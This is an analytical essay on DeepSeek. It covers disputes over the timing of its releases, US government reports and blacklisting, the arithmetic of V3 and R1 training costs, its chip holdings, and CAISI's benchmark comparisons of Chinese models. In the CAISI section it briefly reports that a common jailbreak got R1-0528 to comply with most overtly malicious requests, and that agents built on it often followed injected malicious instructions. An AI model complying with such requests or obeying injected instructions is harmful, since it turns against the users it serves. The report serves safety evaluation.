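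The Stargate announcement is even weaker evidence of deliberate timing. Trump announced the plan after R1 was released, so R1 could have been a response only if Beijing knew about the announcement in advance. The inauguration would have been easier to plan around, but so would any event with a fixed date.

Li's symposium was part of the consultation on the government's annual work report, which the premier delivers each March. Officials must have invited Liang before R1 came out, so they probably already thought well of DeepSeek, perhaps because of V3. If R1 was deliberately released on the day of the symposium, Liang may have chosen the date himself, since a founder about to meet the premier has good reason to release a new model first.

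The House Select Committee on China had a strong incentive to find that the Chinese government had directed R1's release. Its April 2025 report cited research by Graphika, a social media analysis firm, which found that accounts linked to China had promoted and celebrated the model when it came out. The committee did not claim that the government had set the release date, and the accounts could have promoted a popular Chinese product after its release without planning in advance.

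The Chinese government could have orchestrated the releases, since companies need official approval before launching AI products to the public, which gives it some influence over timing. But the public record would look much the same if every lab had picked its own date. Better evidence would be an official instruction, or a lab that held back a finished model until the others were ready. Nothing Atalan or Omaar cited justifies the word "likely", even at the low end of the range that US intelligence analysts give it. The claim was, however, a passing remark in a commentary that otherwise urged Washington not to overreact.

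### Who was surprised, and why

Meyer thought the Trump administration had been as unprepared as the investors. According to *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading American AI developers said they were surprised.

Some people had been paying attention to DeepSeek before January 2025. Its Chinese competitors had been competing with its prices since mid-2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about the company several times, and some Pentagon employees reportedly used its chatbot as early as the fall of 2024.

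The Cipher Brief lists other public signs that US intelligence agencies could have followed. Chinese media had run admiring profiles of DeepSeek since 2023, describing its pursuit of AGI and its 21,000-square-foot office. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, had China's largest program of "computing vouchers", which reimbursed AI developers for computing power, up to a total of 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year.

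These clues are more impressive in hindsight. Many Chinese startups had large offices, ambitious founders and local subsidies, and an analyst who flagged every such startup would have produced a very long list. V2 and V3 were much better warnings because they were evidence about DeepSeek's work. V2 had forced far larger companies to respond, and V3 came with a detailed technical report a month before the markets fell.

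Many Americans probably discounted these signs because they assumed that Chinese companies imitate and seldom innovate, and that a leading model requires an enormous budget for chips. Atalan described the second assumption as the conventional wisdom. Someone who held both would have been inclined to dismiss V3's reported cost as propaganda or to assume that the model couldn't be as good as it looked.

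Chinese leaders had made a similar mistake. Before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, they believed China had largely caught up with the United States in AI, or even passed it, according to Sheehan. Their confidence contributed to a crackdown on Chinese technology companies, because they thought it would do no serious harm. ChatGPT shook that confidence, and they eased AI regulation. Sheehan suggested in January 2025 that DeepSeek's success might eventually tempt them to tighten control again.

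The Cipher Brief concluded from the officials' surprise that the intelligence agencies had done no more than initial research on DeepSeek. That may be right, but outsiders can't see classified warnings, and officials who ignored a warning would also have been surprised. The House Select Committee on China reached a similar conclusion and called the government's approach to preventing strategic surprise "piecemeal".

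The Cipher Brief recommends that the National Intelligence Council draw on private experts to regularly assess which new technologies will matter most, and brief Congress and the public every year. It also recommends looser rules on contact with American companies, because the agencies treat such conversations as intelligence collection and officers need clearance for them. The committee wanted agencies to identify the researchers, data centers, energy projects and smuggling networks that matter most to Chinese progress.

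Looser rules on contact with companies seem the most useful of these ideas. An annual assessment would be too slow for a field in which a Chinese lab matched a new kind of American model in about four months. DeepSeek had published its models and methods, so the government mainly needed people who would read Chinese technical reports as they came out and test the models themselves. Government testers published evaluations of DeepSeek later in 2025, but by then many people were already watching the company.

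### The House report of April 2025

The House Select Committee on China published its report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, on April 16, 2025, with the support of its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi. The report called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security. It opened with a quote from an unnamed American AI executive, who put the US lead at about three months and dismissed claims that it was eighteen months. Neither the executive nor the committee provided measurements to support the three-month estimate.

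The report has four main findings. They concern Americans' data, censorship, copying and chips.

The committee's finding that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China is well supported, because DeepSeek said so itself. The committee also tied the data to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. Researchers at Feroot Security had found links to China Mobile in the code of DeepSeek's login page. The committee admitted that the extent of any data transmission was "unconfirmed", but a few sentences later wrote that DeepSeek "ensures" that Americans' data travels through networks controlled by the Chinese government. The finding applies only to DeepSeek's website and app, not to a company that runs the weights on its own servers.

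The committee's finding on censorship is also solid. It reported that DeepSeek's chatbot altered or suppressed its answers on politically sensitive topics in 85 percent of cases. The figure came from Promptfoo, which makes AI security tools and had deliberately written questions that Chinese censors were likely to block.

The committee thought it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had copied American models through unlawful distillation, a judgment it based mainly on statements from American companies. It also wrote that DeepSeek "appears" to run on Nvidia hardware and "reportedly" uses tens of thousands of restricted chips.

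The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), dropped most of the report's caution and was more alarming and less accurate than the report. It applied the 85 percent figure to all of DeepSeek's responses, implying that the chatbot censored most requests even for recipes or help with spreadsheets. Moolenaar called the app a "weapon" and said "we now know" that it had exploited American models, which the report had called highly likely. The release also misspelled Liang's name.

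Some of the report's evidence is weak. The committee noted that Liang had studied under a professor whose research had military applications, including drone swarms. Many engineering professors in both the United States and China do research with military applications, and a professor's research is a poor guide to what former students do.

Several of the committee's recommendations did not depend on the disputed findings, including more money for export enforcement, rewards for whistleblowers who report smuggling, and a ban on federal purchases of Chinese AI models. A government could reasonably keep a censored chatbot with servers in China off its own computers whether or not DeepSeek had copied anything.

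### The alleged military ties

In June 2025, an anonymous senior State Department official made a more serious accusation. The official told Reuters, in a story NDTV published as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official also said that the company had provided technology services to military research institutions and that it appeared more than 150 times in procurement records for the Chinese military and its suppliers. Reuters could not verify the procurement data.

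Later research confirmed the Chinese military's interest in DeepSeek's models. Reuters found about a dozen 2025 tenders from organizations affiliated with the People's Liberation Army that mentioned DeepSeek's models, according to Taiwan News. The official's count also included defense companies, which may explain part of the difference. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) concluded from procurement documents that the army was adopting DeepSeek and other Chinese AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one request for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command groups of unmanned vehicles.

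These documents are good evidence of what the army wants, but much weaker evidence against the company. DeepSeek's weights are free to download, so a Chinese military contractor can build a product on them without DeepSeek's help or knowledge, just as an American one could. A tender also describes what a buyer hopes to get, and the product may never work or even be delivered. The official had anticipated the first objection and said that DeepSeek's help went beyond open access to its models. This is the most important part of the accusation, and the official offered little public evidence for it beyond the procurement records.

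In a January 2026 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Nvidia's technical support for DeepSeek, the House Select Committee on China (2026) acknowledged that when Nvidia worked with DeepSeek, there was no public indication that the company was a military contractor.

### The blacklisting that did not happen

The government's standard way to act on such accusations was to add the company to the Commerce Department's Entity List. American companies need a license to send goods, software or technology to a listed company, and the department usually refuses. A listing would also have made it harder for DeepSeek to rent American chips in foreign data centers, which Chinese companies are otherwise allowed to do. It would not have stopped Americans from downloading DeepSeek's models, because the list only restricts exports to a company.

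In June 2026, Reuters' *Exclusive-US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* reported that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek to the blacklist in 2025, but the Commerce Department had never published the decision. Listings for more than 100 other companies were also pending, including CXMT, China's leading maker of memory chips. Reuters relied on anonymous sources, who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing. The department did not comment on DeepSeek.

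By then the department had not added anyone to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, complained that trade policy was overshadowing national security. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry had urged Washington to stop "weaponizing" trade and technology.

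If the sources are right, officials from several departments thought the case against DeepSeek was strong enough for a listing, and others held it back for diplomatic reasons. The delay is therefore not a sign that officials had changed their minds about the company. The committee's approval doesn't prove the accusations, since its evidence remains secret.

Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department added seven companies to the list in November 2026. DeepSeek was not among them. All seven were in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, and the department cited a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users.

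## What DeepSeek's models cost and which chips it had

The "$6 million" figure that alarmed investors in January 2025 came from a table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek multiplied the total hours its chips spent on V3's final training run by $2, an assumed price for renting one chip for an hour. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. An H800 calculates as fast as the better-known H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

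DeepSeek published no cost for R1 until September 2025, when the journal Nature printed a peer-reviewed account of the model. The cost breakdown in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) assumes the same $2 an hour, so the two costs are easy to add together.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
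| V3: final adjustments | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, a first reasoning model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The three V3 rows total 2.788 million GPU hours and $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated that this total excludes its earlier research and trial runs with other designs and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of gathering the training text. DeepSeek mostly ran its own machines, but the dollar figure is based on a rental price, which covers only the share of a chip's purchase cost for the hours it is used.

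DeepSeek used the outputs of a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning during its final adjustments. The 5,000 GPU hours reported for those adjustments also can't include training the R1-series model if that took anywhere near the 101,000 that R1-Zero took.

### Checking the arithmetic

Many people suspected DeepSeek of understating its costs. One way to check is to estimate how much computation the main training run needed, then see whether the chips and time DeepSeek reported would have been enough.

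Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word) for each parameter, or weight, in use. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The 2.664 million hours come to about 9.6 billion seconds, so each chip must have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. The H800 is rated at roughly 990 trillion for 16-bit arithmetic, so the chips ran at about 35 percent of that speed. V3's training mostly used 8-bit numbers, for which the rating is about twice as high, making the figure 17 percent. Both percentages are believable, whereas 90 percent would have suggested that DeepSeek was hiding chip-hours.

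*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the company, reported 385 trillion operations a second per chip, or 39 percent of the 16-bit rating. This is higher than the rule-of-six estimate because that rule leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another. Applying the paper's total of 250 billion operations per token to the reported tokens and hours gives 386 trillion a second. At the paper's reported pace of 272.8 billion tokens a day, training would take a little over 54 days and 2,048 chips would use 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly what DeepSeek first reported.

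Epoch AI made a similar check soon after R1 came out and found no evidence that DeepSeek was underreporting. It calculated that the chips ran at 23 percent of their 8-bit rating, because it assumed a slower version of the H800. Epoch AI was puzzled instead that the run had taken so many hours, since a model of this design could in principle have needed fewer.

All of these inputs come from DeepSeek, so the check shows only that its account is consistent. Anyone can confirm the model's size from the published weights, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that outsiders can't verify the number of tokens. If DeepSeek had secretly used twice as many tokens and chip-hours, the run would have cost about $11 million, which is still cheap. For the true cost to reach $50 million, DeepSeek would have had to hide more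 than 120 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI considers 14.8 trillion normal for a model this large.

The House Select Committee on China later obtained internal Nvidia records that also put V3's training at 2.788 million hours. The sentence the committee quoted is nearly identical to one in DeepSeek's technical report, so someone at Nvidia probably copied it, and the records are probably not independent confirmation. The committee also wrote that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently. If so, they were at least in a good position to notice a false number.

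### How V3 saved computation

The largest saving came from a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. In most layers of V3, DeepSeek divided the parameters among 256 small networks, or experts. A component called a router scores the experts for each token and activates the best eight, along with one shared expert that handles every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B needs 2,448 billion operations per token, almost ten times as many as V3.

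If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the chips that hold them become overloaded while other chips sit idle. Developers usually deal with this by penalizing uneven use during training, but a strong penalty can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small number to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowered the number for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

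The experts are also spread across different chips, so data must travel between them. In V3's training, this communication would have taken about as long as the calculation. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a schedule that let the chips calculate with one batch of data while another was in transit, and they sent each token to no more than four machines. Both measures helped make up for the H800's slower connections.

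The next saving came from using less precise numbers. An 8-bit number takes half the memory of a 16-bit one, and chips can process it about twice as fast, but 8 bits cover only a narrow range of values. If one number in a large block is much larger than the rest, scaling the block to fit it pushes the others toward zero. DeepSeek scaled its numbers in small groups, often of 128, so that an extreme value would affect only its own group. It also moved running totals into a more precise format at short intervals and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error differed from that of 16-bit training by less than 0.25 percent.

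Compressed attention memory mostly saves money after training, when people use the model. Each new token in an answer depends on all the earlier ones, so the software stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation. V3 compresses these results and reconstructs what it needs with some extra arithmetic. The compressed results take up about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore uses about 7 gigabytes instead of 52 on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, which lets a machine serve more people at once.

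That helps explain R1's low price, but probably isn't the main reason. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's large profit margin and DeepSeek's very small one. R1's price is therefore poor evidence of how efficient the model was.

Not all of these methods were new. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis report, that leading American labs had been training with 8-bit numbers for some time. They considered the compressed attention memory, which DeepSeek had already used in V2, a real innovation and reported that many American labs had taken notice of it.

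### What R1 added

R1 started from V3's basic model, before the final adjustments. DeepSeek first made R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and software scores them, for example by comparing the result with the known solution. Each answer's score then becomes:

(reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

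Suppose the model writes 16 answers, of which four are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a correct answer scores about +1.7 standard deviations from the average and a wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning in the correct answers more likely and that in the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how far the model can change at once. If all 16 answers are wrong, there is nothing to learn from the question. The method therefore needs a strong model to start with, which is why building V3 took most of the work.

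Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek repeated this for about 8,000 steps. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reported that R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the basic V3 model and trained it first on a few thousand readable examples, then with more reinforcement learning and a larger set of examples covering writing and other general tasks.

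Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, and training R1 took another 80 hours on the same chips. Epoch AI had estimated that this stage cost about $1 million, more than three times the $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had left the computing figures out of its January paper because they would reveal that the company had more chips than it admitted. The figures DeepSeek eventually published don't support that suspicion, although they are the company's own and don't count failed attempts.

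The new figure soon caused another misunderstanding. A CTV News headline said DeepSeek's "hit AI model" cost just $294,000 to train. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that this was in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on V3. The $294,000 is about 5 percent of the combined cost.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

Alexandr Wang, who then ran the American AI data company Scale AI, told CNBC in January 2025 that his "understanding" was that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. The US had banned sales of that chip to China, and Wang thought that was why DeepSeek couldn't talk about them. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with DeepSeek, replied "Obviously" (Fortune, 2025). Wang's explanation for DeepSeek's silence may be right, but the silence isn't evidence that DeepSeek had the chips, because a company without them would also have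 said nothing about them.

Wang had probably misstated an estimate by SemiAnalysis. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20, and warned that this was not the same as 50,000 H100s. Amodei made the same mistake in interviews and corrected it in his essay.

Patel and colleagues' figure of 50,000 chips includes about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The other 30,000 are presumably H20s, which are weak for training but good for answering users' questions. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek shared the chips with the hedge fund High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. They put spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and operating costs at $944 million.

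SemiAnalysis's estimate is the most detailed public one, but the company sells the underlying data and limits much of the article to paying subscribers, so most readers can't check it. A University of Virginia policy paper, NSDPI (2025), called the reports of 50,000 Hopper chips "unsubstantiated".

Some parts of the estimate are also more credible than others. The H800s are easy to believe because Nvidia could legally sell the chip to China until October 2023. Gregory Allen testified to Congress that Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year before the ban. Amodei priced 50,000 Hopper chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, 10,000 H800s would account for only about 2 percent of those sales.

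The serious accusation is about H100s. Amodei reasoned that any H100s DeepSeek had must have been smuggled. But Patel and colleagues wrote only that DeepSeek had "access" to them, which could include chips it rented legally in another country. Nvidia said DeepSeek had fully complied with export controls, though saying otherwise would have embarrassed the company.

Claims Journal (2025) reported that by April 2025 the House Select Committee on China was using a higher figure, crediting DeepSeek with at least 60,000 Nvidia processors based on information from SemiAnalysis. The extra 10,000 may be older A100 chips. The committee's Democrats wrote in a press release that DeepSeek "was reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips". That wording treats an estimate of the chips available to two companies as the number used to make the model.

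DeepSeek's papers describe particular clusters rather than all the chips it owns. They list 2,048 H800s for V3, 512 for R1 and some A100s for a smaller trial model. The best-documented chips in the dispute are 10,000 A100s, which Goodrich (2025), in *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek’s Sputnik Moment*, says DeepSeek bought in 2021, before the export controls. NSDPI says that DeepSeek described a cluster of that size in one of its papers.

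Zhao and colleagues also wrote that they had designed the network connecting V3's chips to support up to 16,384, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" had limited them to just over two thousand. If DeepSeek had 10,000 H800s, it is odd that it didn't connect more of them. It may have kept the rest in other places or needed them for other work. DeepSeek also had a motive to say it was short of chips, because admitting it had banned ones could have brought sanctions.

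By September 2025, when The Decoder published *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, Nvidia had confirmed that the H800s used for R1 were delivered before the restrictions. Nvidia's confirmation supports DeepSeek's account of those 512 chips, but not of any others.

Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, examined more recent evidence about DeepSeek's Chinese chips, a leaked transcript of a meeting between Liang and investors. Liang reportedly told them that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer B-series chips. Cunningham found the comparison reasonable for answering users, but estimated that training a leading model would take eight to ten Huawei chips for each Nvidia one, which would make the 16,000 equal to 1,600 to 2,000 Nvidia chips.

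The dispute over DeepSeek's chip stock has little bearing on the $5.576 million figure. If DeepSeek had 10,000 H800s, they could have supplied almost 88 million chip-hours a year, and training V3 would have used about 3 percent of that. With only the 2,048 it acknowledged, training would have used about 16 percent. In either case, DeepSeek had plenty of chip time left for experiments, whose costs the figure excludes.

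### Was V3 cheaper than expected?

Amodei accepted DeepSeek's figure for the cost of training V3 and argued that it was not extraordinary. Developers keep finding better methods, so the cost of training a model of a given quality keeps falling. Amodei guessed that it falls by a factor of about four each year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, so by then an equally good model should have cost a third or a quarter as much. He thought V3 was enough worse than Sonnet to halve the expected cost again, so about one-eighth of Sonnet's cost would be normal.

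He gave Sonnet's cost only as "a few $10M's". If it was $40 million, the trend would put V3's cost at one-eighth of that, or $5 million, which is close to what DeepSeek reported. V3 would be behind the trend if Sonnet cost $20 million, since it would have cost more than a quarter as much, and slightly ahead if Sonnet cost $50 million, since it would have cost one-ninth as much.

The argument depends heavily on the factor of four, for which Amodei offered little evidence. Patel and colleagues cite estimates of the same size, but the only published measurement he gave was a 2020 finding, by a team he led, of about 1.68 times a year. At that rate, V3 should have been only 3.4 times cheaper to train than Sonnet, so it would be ahead of the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $19 million. Amodei believed progress had sped up a great deal since 2020, and the 2020 figure leaves out hardware improvements.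 He also mentioned that Sonnet's price, 15 months after GPT-4 came out, was about a tenth of GPT-4's. That works out to a factor of about six a year, but prices also depend on profit margins.

Comparing V3 with Meta's models makes DeepSeek look better. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, five months before V3. If costs fall by a factor of four each year, they should fall by a little under half in five months. But V3 needed about 90 percent less computation per token than Llama 3.1 405B and, by DeepSeek's own tests, performed better. Epoch AI made a similar comparison with the smaller Llama 3 70B, which took about twice as much computation as V3 and performed much worse.

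So V3 was far ahead of the best open American models and, if Amodei's figures are right, roughly on trend compared with the best closed ones. This may explain some of the shock. Anthropic didn't publish its methods, so outsiders judged what a leading model required mostly from Meta, which did publish but was one of the less efficient developers. Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs in software efficiency, which fits Amodei's account.

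Amodei had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. Anthropic competes with the company, and he had called for stronger export controls a few weeks earlier. He said openly that he wanted to show that DeepSeek's success didn't weaken the case for controls. Only Anthropic can check what Sonnet cost. But he also helped a competitor by accepting the $6 million figure and praising V3's "genuine and impressive innovations".

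The cost trend alone does not support Amodei's conclusion about controls. If costs fall by a factor of four each year, a model that costs $48 million to train today will cost $3 million in two years. Limiting China's chips could then delay a given level of capability there, but not prevent it for long. He argued that companies would spend the savings on still better models, so whoever had the most chips would stay ahead.

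### What it cost to develop V3

In Sheehan and Winter-Levy's discussion in January 2025, Winter-Levy said the $6 million was almost certainly a marginal cost, the extra cost of one more training run for a company that already had the chips, staff and data centers. His comment has held up well. It was a mistake to compare that figure with the billions that American companies spend on everything they do. The fair comparison is with another model's final run, and by that measure V3 was perhaps four to nine times cheaper than Sonnet. Patel and colleagues called the $6 million figure "wrong", but they were objecting to people treating it as the full cost, which DeepSeek had not claimed.

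Developing V3 from scratch would have cost much more than its final training run. The 2,048 chips alone would cost about $41 million at $20,000 each, although their owner could reuse them for other models. Cunningham suggests that a final run may take a fifth or less of the computing in a development program. If that was true of V3, the program's computing cost at least $28 million at DeepSeek's own hourly price. Goodrich cites outside estimates of about $100 million, including engineering and other accumulated costs. The Decoder found estimates ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

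SemiAnalysis's figure of $1.6 billion for servers also covers other models, service to users and a hedge fund's trading, so it is too broad to be the cost of V3. V3 seems most likely to have cost between about $30 million and $100 million, but only DeepSeek knows how many experiments it ran before the training run it reported.

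## US government tests of Chinese models

The abilities of DeepSeek's models are much easier to check than their cost. In the US government, CAISI tests them. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the center to study leading Chinese models and publish its evaluations. By September 2026 it had published six.

| Published | Model | Developer | What CAISI reported on |
|---|---|---|---|
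| September 2025 | R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | DeepSeek | Ability, cost, security, censorship, adoption |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Ability, censorship, adoption |
| May 2026 | V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Ability, cost |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Ability, security, safeguards |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Cyber ability and safeguards, with Britain's AI Security Institute |
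| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Cyber ability |

### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI first tested three DeepSeek models: R1, an update called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. It compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built privately with universities and other agencies. NIST announced that the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

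Lutnick said the results showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind". That was true in cybersecurity but not in general knowledge. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, V3.1 scored 40 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5. On MMLU-Pro, which covers academic subjects, V3.1 scored 89.0 and GPT-5 scored 89.8.

The differences in security were larger. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks using software such as email. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist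 Party narratives as the American models did.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation five weeks later. CAISI called K2 the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1, including in cybersecurity and mathematics. K2's scores were somewhat better than that description suggests. It did no better than V3.1 on Cybench, but it scored 50.5 percent on the other cybersecurity test, compared with V3.1's 36.7 percent, and its 93.1 percent on one of the mathematics tests was slightly above GPT-5's score. In software engineering, K2 scored 56.2 percent and GPT-5 scored 63.0 percent.

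The censorship results depended heavily on language. K2 agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English. An American company that tested the model only in English would have missed most of this agreement.

### How CAISI scores a model

CAISI needed a single score for each model before it could estimate how many months behind V4 Pro was. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model has an ability and every task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. On CAISI's points scale, the formula is:

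chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. Each extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI's software estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. The method can compare models that took different tests because it accounts for how hard the tests were.

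In CAISI's V4 results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task (10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14). If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, or at odds of 1 to 1, GPT-5.5's odds are 14 to 1, so it solves the task about 93 percent of the time.

The difference in benchmark scores is smaller than this because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose a test has two tasks, and V4 solves one 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, for an average of 50. With 14 times the odds, GPT-5.5 would solve the easy one 99 percent of the time and the hard one 61 percent, for an average of 80. On a real software test called PortBench, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

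CAISI converts points into months by finding an American model of similar ability and checking when it came out. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. If GPT-5 also scored around 800, the best American score had risen by some 460 points in eight months, or almost 60 a month. At that rate, the 28-point margin of error CAISI gives for V4's score equals only about half a month, and the choice of tests affects the estimate much more.

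### Two months or eight

According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 was about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had been out for about two months. But on CAISI's scale, V4 scored about 200 points lower than Opus 4.6, which scored 999.

DeepSeek doesn't seem to have invented its numbers. CAISI ran V4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and reproduced the score that DeepSeek had reported. The two disagreed because they used different tests. These are CAISI's scores, in percent:

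| Test | Subject | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Held out | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| PortBench | Software | Held out | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Public | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Public | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
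| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Public | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

V4 averaged slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on the last six tests, which fits DeepSeek's claim, but it was 14 to 17 points behind on the first three. DeepSeek's report included none of those three, and DeepSeek could not have run PortBench because CAISI keeps the questions private.

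The table offers only weak evidence that V4 had seen the public questions during training. Software engineering has one public test and one held-out test, and V4 scored 74 percent on the public one and 44 percent on the other. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, dropped from 73 to 41. If leaked questions helped V4, they seem to have helped OpenAI's model just as much. V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, even though its tasks are public.

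More likely, the first three tests are better at separating strong models from weaker ones. All four models scored at least 90 percent on every mathematics test, so those tests could hardly have shown a large gap. That makes eight months the better estimate of V4's overall lag. Someone who only wanted help with such science and mathematics problems could still reasonably have treated V4 as equal to Opus 4.6.

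### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and placed it roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and with Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber ability. By those dates, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall and four months behind in cybersecurity.

PortBench results again counted against the developer's claim. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, well below Opus 4.8's 61 percent. This time GLM-5.2 also trailed on the public software test, SWE-Bench Verified, where it scored 75 percent, compared with 87 for Opus 4.8 and 79 for the earlier Opus 4.6.

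The overall lag appears to have fallen from eight months to six between the two evaluations, but this is weak evidence that China was catching up, because CAISI had changed the tests. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done poorly, and added ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test for which it had no V4 score. GLM-5.2 and V4 scored within about two points of each other on most of the tests given to both, and V4 was slightly ahead on PortBench. The exception was CTF-Archive-Diamond, where GLM-5.2 led by seven points.

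The evidence of a narrowing gap is better in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

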